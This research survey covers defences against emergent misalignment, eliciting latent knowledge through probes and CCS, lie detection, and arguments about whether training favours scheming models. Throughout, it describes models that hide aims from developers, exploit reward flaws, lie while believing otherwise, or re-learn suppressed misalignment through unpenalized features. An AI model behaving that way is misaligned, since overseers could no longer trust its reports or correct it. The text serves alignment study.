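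Limiting an adapter's rank excludes most possible changes to the model but not the harmful one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. That makes sense if learning to be harmful in general mostly strengthens a character the model already represents. Learning to give harmful advice only on medical questions also requires detecting when the subject is medical, so a tight limit on rank could even favour the general solution.

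| Restriction | What it rules out | How broad misalignment could still develop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected updates | Predicted drift outside the corridor | Through changes the questions don't measure |
| Concept ablation | Use of the chosen directions during training | Through other directions |
| Gradient routing | Chosen examples changing chosen parts | In the parts left open to them |
| Low-rank adapter | Changes of higher rank | Through a change of rank 1 |

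All four impose hard limits on training, but none rules out the broad solution. They only make it harder to learn, and a low-rank adapter may not have even that effect.

### Supplying the bad trait during training

*Preventive persona steering* falls between the two groups. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025. They first prompt a model to behave either as an evil assistant or as a helpful one and take the average difference e between its activations. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation vector h at one layer with

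h + αe,

and they remove the addition afterwards. Adding the evil trait may seem perverse, but it takes away the reason to learn it. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to predict when activations lie 5 units further along e than usual. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce those 5 units. If the steering already supplies them, the weights can stay as they are, and the trait disappears when the steering stops.

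Like an architectural constraint, the method changes the network's computation, but only during training. It adds no loss term and does not make any solution impossible. The setting α plays a role similar to a penalty weight.

*Inoculation prompting* does the same thing with an instruction, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which developers include in the training examples and leave out when they use the finished model. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Presenting insecure code as teaching material has a similar effect.

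### Comparisons on the same task

Kaczér and colleagues tested these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four sets of harmful training examples: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They wanted each method to stop the model from learning the broad lesson while still letting it learn the narrow one. The narrow lesson, such as giving bad medical advice, is also undesirable, but testing for it shows whether a method blocks only the broad lesson or prevents learning in general. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets.

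| Method | Misaligned answers, other subjects | Incoherent answers, other subjects | Misaligned answers, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% good examples, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
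| 5% random questions, answered by the original model | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% good examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty and persona steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also made the narrow lesson much weaker. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at the chosen weight. Inoculation was more effective in a 32-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single run, and the answers on other subjects cover only 24 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

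The selected examples suppressed the broad lesson and left the narrow one intact, and answers were more coherent than with no defence. Random questions that the original model had answered itself worked nearly as well. Kaczér and colleagues chose the selected examples from a large collection of ordinary questions and answers. They looked for answers that several deliberately misaligned models found much harder to predict than the original model did, scoring each by

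(loss under misaligned models − loss under original model)/(loss under original model + ε),

where ε is a small constant. They dropped refusals, which scored highly but made the model incoherent. The score measures how well an example separates the broad lesson from the narrow one. A model that has learned to behave badly everywhere predicts such an example poorly, so the two lessons no longer fit the training data equally well. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels worked in the same way.

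The methods also differ in how much they reduce performance on harmless tasks. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide had swapped meanings. In the second, it had to answer questions in Faroese. In the third, a smaller model learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning.

| Method | Swapped symbols (hardest level) | Faroese | Mathematics |
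|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 66.3% |
| No defence | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona steering | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% good examples, random | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |

The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols, where the right answer is one the original model would almost never give. It did no harm in Faroese, so it is unclear how much it would hinder learning on typical tasks. Persona steering left the mathematics model far worse than before training. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and steering it towards evil probably made those answers worse.

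*Selective Generalization* reached a different conclusion about mixing in good examples. Azarbal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and tested every defence with the same 300 or so examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. Giving them more weight improved alignment but made the model learn the medical advice less well. The two best compromises were the KL penalty on the same examples and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers.

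The number of examples doesn't explain the disagreement, since 5% of Kaczér and colleagues' training set is only 270. But their examples covered a wider range of requests, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a more diverse set. Some of the 300 answers were not especially good, because they came from a dataset that only marks one answer as better than another. Mixing trains the model to reproduce those answers, whereas the KL penalty uses the same prompts to preserve the original model's responses. The studies also used different thresholds for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only those below 30.

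A small experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows how good examples can fail to correct a model's behaviour beyond the cases they cover. A model learned to colour points according to their position and an accompanying word. The researchers then retrained it with the colours reversed for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding correctly coloured examples with one word from another category usually corrected that word and little else. With five words, the correction sometimes spread to other categories, but accuracy recovered slowly for negative emotions, the category most similar to positive emotions.

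Azarbal and colleagues also tested harder restrictions. SafeLoRA projects an adapter's changes onto a "safe" subspace, and O-LoRA makes the adapters for the task and for good behaviour use perpendicular subspaces. Both performed poorly. A third method removes from each task gradient the part that lies along the gradient for the good examples. In a second experiment, a model became too willing to agree after learning arithmetic from conversations in which the user was always right. The third method gave the best result there, but results varied a lot over six seeds, so this ranking is tentative.

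Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, persona steering and inoculation over a range of strengths. They found that BLOCK-EM kept more of the trained behaviour for the same reduction in misalignment. They did not test the other leading method, selected good examples, so we don't know which of the two is better.

### Whether suppressed behaviour returns

A defence that works for one pass through the data may fail with further training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the BLOCK-EM penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty weights. They considered three explanations: the meaning of the features had changed, layers above the penalized layer had learned to produce misalignment despite the penalty, or the model was using other features at or below the penalized layer.

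The evidence favours the third explanation. The sparse autoencoder still described the layer's activations well, which makes the first less likely. Misalignment returned even when the upper layers were frozen, so it didn't depend on changes to them. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalized layer's activations with the original model's as each word was generated. They also found new features in that layer that could control misbehaviour. Penalizing both the new and old features kept misalignment lower during long training.

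Zhu and colleagues saw the same kind of evasion across layers. When they penalized seven layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, movement along the safety direction fell almost to zero in those layers but continued in later ones. The model remained unsafe until they extended the penalty to 14 layers. In the larger model, extending the penalty too far made that model less safe. Liu and colleagues leave open whether longer training would circumvent their corridor.

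Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that a model trained with a KL penalty becomes broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty. One would expect this if the broad solution has the lower loss. The penalty holds the model at the narrow solution but doesn't make that solution stable once the penalty is removed.

In other cases the behaviour survives in a form that an ordinary test would miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three defences that developers use in practice. All three reduced misalignment, but some of what remained now appeared only in certain contexts, including harmless ones. Models trained with inoculation prompts can also still show the bad trait if a prompt draws it out.

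Repairing a misaligned model may be easy too, though the evidence is mixed. Wang et al. found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. In the first experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also removed the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that speed came from differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

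### From inductive bias to traits such as scheming

Researchers can calculate the size of a network's weights and the length of its description. *Scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, is much more abstract. A reader of the online essay *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* doubted that these properties and scheming belong in the same theory, because research on inductive bias usually concerns much less abstract properties than scheming.

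The essay's author agreed and prefers to avoid the term. The author proposes measuring models' "generalization propensities" directly, by training them on a narrow set of examples, then testing for a broader trait. Emergent misalignment is the main example. Researchers can repeat such a test with different training methods to see which change the outcome, without first reducing the trait to a property of the weights.

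Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before training models to behave well, they trained them on documents discussing the principles the models should follow. Two models given different documents could end up with different values, even after identical training in good behaviour. The documents changed what each model learned from the same data, much as meta-learned starting weights did for small networks.

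The size of the weight change helps to explain why models learn the broad lesson from bad advice, so the low-level approach isn't hopeless. But nobody has a comparable measure for scheming, which is also hard to measure directly. Training on behaviour can't easily select against a model that schemes, which the essay gives as a reason for studying generalization. A model that hides its aims could also pass tests of behaviour.

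## Getting a model to report what it knows: penalties, small probes and counterexamples

If behavioural tests can miss information that a model conceals, developers might train the model to answer questions about that information. But they can only train on questions whose answers people can check. On those questions, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe.

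*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond watched by a camera. A *predictor* network takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. The system carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. These actions may be too complicated for people to follow. If the actions let a thief take the diamond but leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

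To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. It could learn either of two rules:

- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words.
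- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly if people labelled it correctly. After the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Labelling mistakes favour the simulator over an honest model, because the simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that if the evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluators. A second theorem shows that even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee honesty if the evaluators would make mistakes elsewhere. It assumes that training doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform equally well. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator, or whether a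 penalty or a structural limit could make it produce an honest agent instead.

### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always favour the translator. For each proposal, they tried to imagine a case where the simulator would receive a lower penalty. One plausible case, however unlikely, was enough for them to count the proposal as a failure, because they wanted a method that works in the worst case. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that the penalties would usually fail.

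A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, might favour the translator because it only has to record how the predictor represents each human concept. The simulator needs the whole human model, including the links between concepts and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video.

But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation may be short if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents atoms or physical fields, the translator needs a definition of a person in those terms. If the predictor's description of the world differs enough from the human's, the simulator becomes simpler than the translator and the penalty selects it.

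A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator over the simulator. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the translator only has to look up the result, while the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude. But the lookup can still be slow. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may need to read a great many of them, whereas the simulator's computation time need not grow with the predictor.

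Suppose the translator takes a billion operations and the simulator a million. Any penalty on time then favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also mention a hard limit on the reporter's computation, but any limit that allows the translator also allows the simulator. Such a limit helps only if the simulator is slower than the translator.

They consider this counterexample less decisive than the one for complexity. Drawing conclusions about the real world can be extremely hard, and the translator can reuse the predictor's work, so the simulator might be slower than the translator on a training set full of hard problems. But the designers would need problems that the translator gets right and a fast simulator gets wrong, and there might be some, such as an encrypted message, that neither could solve.

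Another penalty grows with the amount of computation the predictor used to produce the activations that the reporter reads. The predictor produces the predicted video last, so reading it incurs the largest penalty. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator also needs later activations that represent whether the screen will rip. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

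A reporter can reduce its computation time by stopping early. It looks for evidence that the diamond will be in the room *or* that a person will believe it is, and answers "yes" when it finds either. If this ever saves time in training, the penalty favours this reporter over the translator. Suppose a careful thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. The reporter therefore answers "yes" before the thief takes the diamond.

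Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing inconsistent answers across many situations. A reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest, but this might take more computation than honesty, so they thought consistency penalties made time penalties more promising. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a different kind of test, which checks whether the reporter would help someone predict human answers. A reporter could pass this test by containing a scrambled human simulator, which wouldn't help with the prediction but would still give the unintended answers.

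### A probe too small to simulate a person

Designers can also make the reporter too small to contain a model of a person. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(θ · x + b),

where x is the vector of activations, θ and b are the probe's adjustable numbers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a layer with 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and performs one weighted sum. It can't work through what a person would conclude from a video.

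The restriction fails if the main network has already worked out what people believe. Predicting human writing often requires predicting those beliefs, so a language model probably represents them as well as the facts, and a probe could read either. The restriction can also exclude the translator if no single weighted sum of the activations recovers the truth.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on easy questions still find the truth on harder ones. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter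 of Bob's. A probe could learn either to detect the truth or to predict the model's answer during training, because the two matched on Alice's questions.

The best probe mostly detected the truth. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe closed 75% of the gap between them, scoring about 0.79. Probes on middle layers generalized more reliably than probes on later layers.

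This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But Bob's errors follow simple artificial rules, and the same fine-tuning taught the model the correct answers for Alice. Separating the truth from a detailed model of human belief could be much harder.

### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe usually requires correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a loss that penalizes logically inconsistent answers. Its method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), combines this soft preference with a hard limit on the probe's size.

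For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they make one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They record the model's activations for both, then subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to "Yes" and "No" being the right answer, the loss for each question is

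[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so the researchers have to settle that separately.

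CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting questions with wrong answers in the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions an animal.

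| Question | Truth: p⁺, p⁻ | Mentions an animal: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss for either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property. For example, a model's activations may contain no direction that corresponds to mentioning an animal. The property the probe finds therefore depends on what the probe can express and on its other inductive biases, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason for these to favour truth.

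Their experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion. In another experiment, the prompt only implied a character's opinion, but almost half the probes still learned it for the questions it concerned. This is close to the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared, in which the probe reports someone's belief instead of the truth.

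The consistency loss may contribute little to the results. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS's predictions were similar to those of a standard method that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features.

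### Honesty on questions people can't check

Researchers can't score answers that nobody can check. They therefore use questions whose answers they know and keep those answers out of training.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made such tests more realistic by adding features that a model might represent more prominently than truth. They compared CCS and other unsupervised methods with probes trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the loss on the easy statements.

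No method was reliable. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On questions about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Combining methods helped only in some cases, and the Cluster-norm repair didn't change the conclusion.

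Probes may work better with larger models. When used to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning for honesty would work.

Fine-tuning has produced more encouraging results. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit their mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives in very different settings. But those objectives came from instructions in the prompt, and objectives learned in training might be harder to draw out.

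*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model an "honest persona" that researchers can switch on. When they tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward, the persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. It often listed them even in an empty conversation, although its training had included no such task. The researchers acknowledge that the persona relies partly on shortcuts because another model wrote its training examples.

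It is also unclear how much these gains depend on the honesty examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models that suppress some of their learned knowledge, and a control dataset of ordinary chat also produced high honesty scores.

Training a model on falsehoods doesn't reliably make it dishonest about other things either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew caused little dishonesty on unrelated matters. If honesty isn't a single trait that training can strengthen, a model's honest answers to easy questions are weaker evidence that it will answer hard ones honestly.

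Probes have done badly on models trained to lie. Earlier tests were hard to interpret because a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it. To avoid this problem, Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed what they denied in their answers. One used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

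Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% on models instructed to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained liars (chance is 50%). A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs, which favoured this detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

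### Whether simplicity and speed favour scheming

Christiano and colleagues expect a solution for honest reporting to help against scheming too, because both problems need a penalty that separates policies with the same training loss. A scheming model performs well in training substantially as a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level would do this if trained with standard methods.

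One argument for expecting scheming is that many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well until it has more power, but few goals are the ones its designers intended. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should overfit badly. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new examples than succeed on both, yet networks usually generalize. Belrose and Pope also object to treating all goals as equally likely, and doubt that networks have inner goals separate from their behaviour.

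Some critics of the essay agree that a count of equally likely goals is weak evidence. Others answer that networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent years finding methods that prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This comparison is also limited because a schemer would do well on the held-back examples that expose overfitting. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned neither a random goal nor the intended one, which suggests that inductive bias matters more than the number of goals but doesn't necessarily favour the intended goal.

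Simplicity could favour scheming because training can produce whichever long-term goal is easiest to represent, and the intended goal may be complicated. But a schemer must also represent the intended goal to act as if it shared that goal, so overall it may be very little simpler than a model that does share it. The simplicity bias measured in image classifiers can't settle this, because those experiments compared cues whose difficulty researchers could measure.

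Pressure for speed seems to favour the intended goal, because a model with that goal only needs to work out how to behave well, while a schemer also has to consider whether good behaviour still serves its other aims. But this extra reasoning may be brief if the schemer can settle on good behaviour until its situation changes. A standard transformer also uses about the same computation for each word it writes, whatever its aims, so designers might have to create the pressure themselves, for example by limiting the length of its written reasoning.

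A speed preference could also lead to a model that doesn't scheme but still lacks the intended goal. In the diamond example, the human simulator has no plan to gain power, but it can be faster than the translator and will still report that a stolen diamond is safe.
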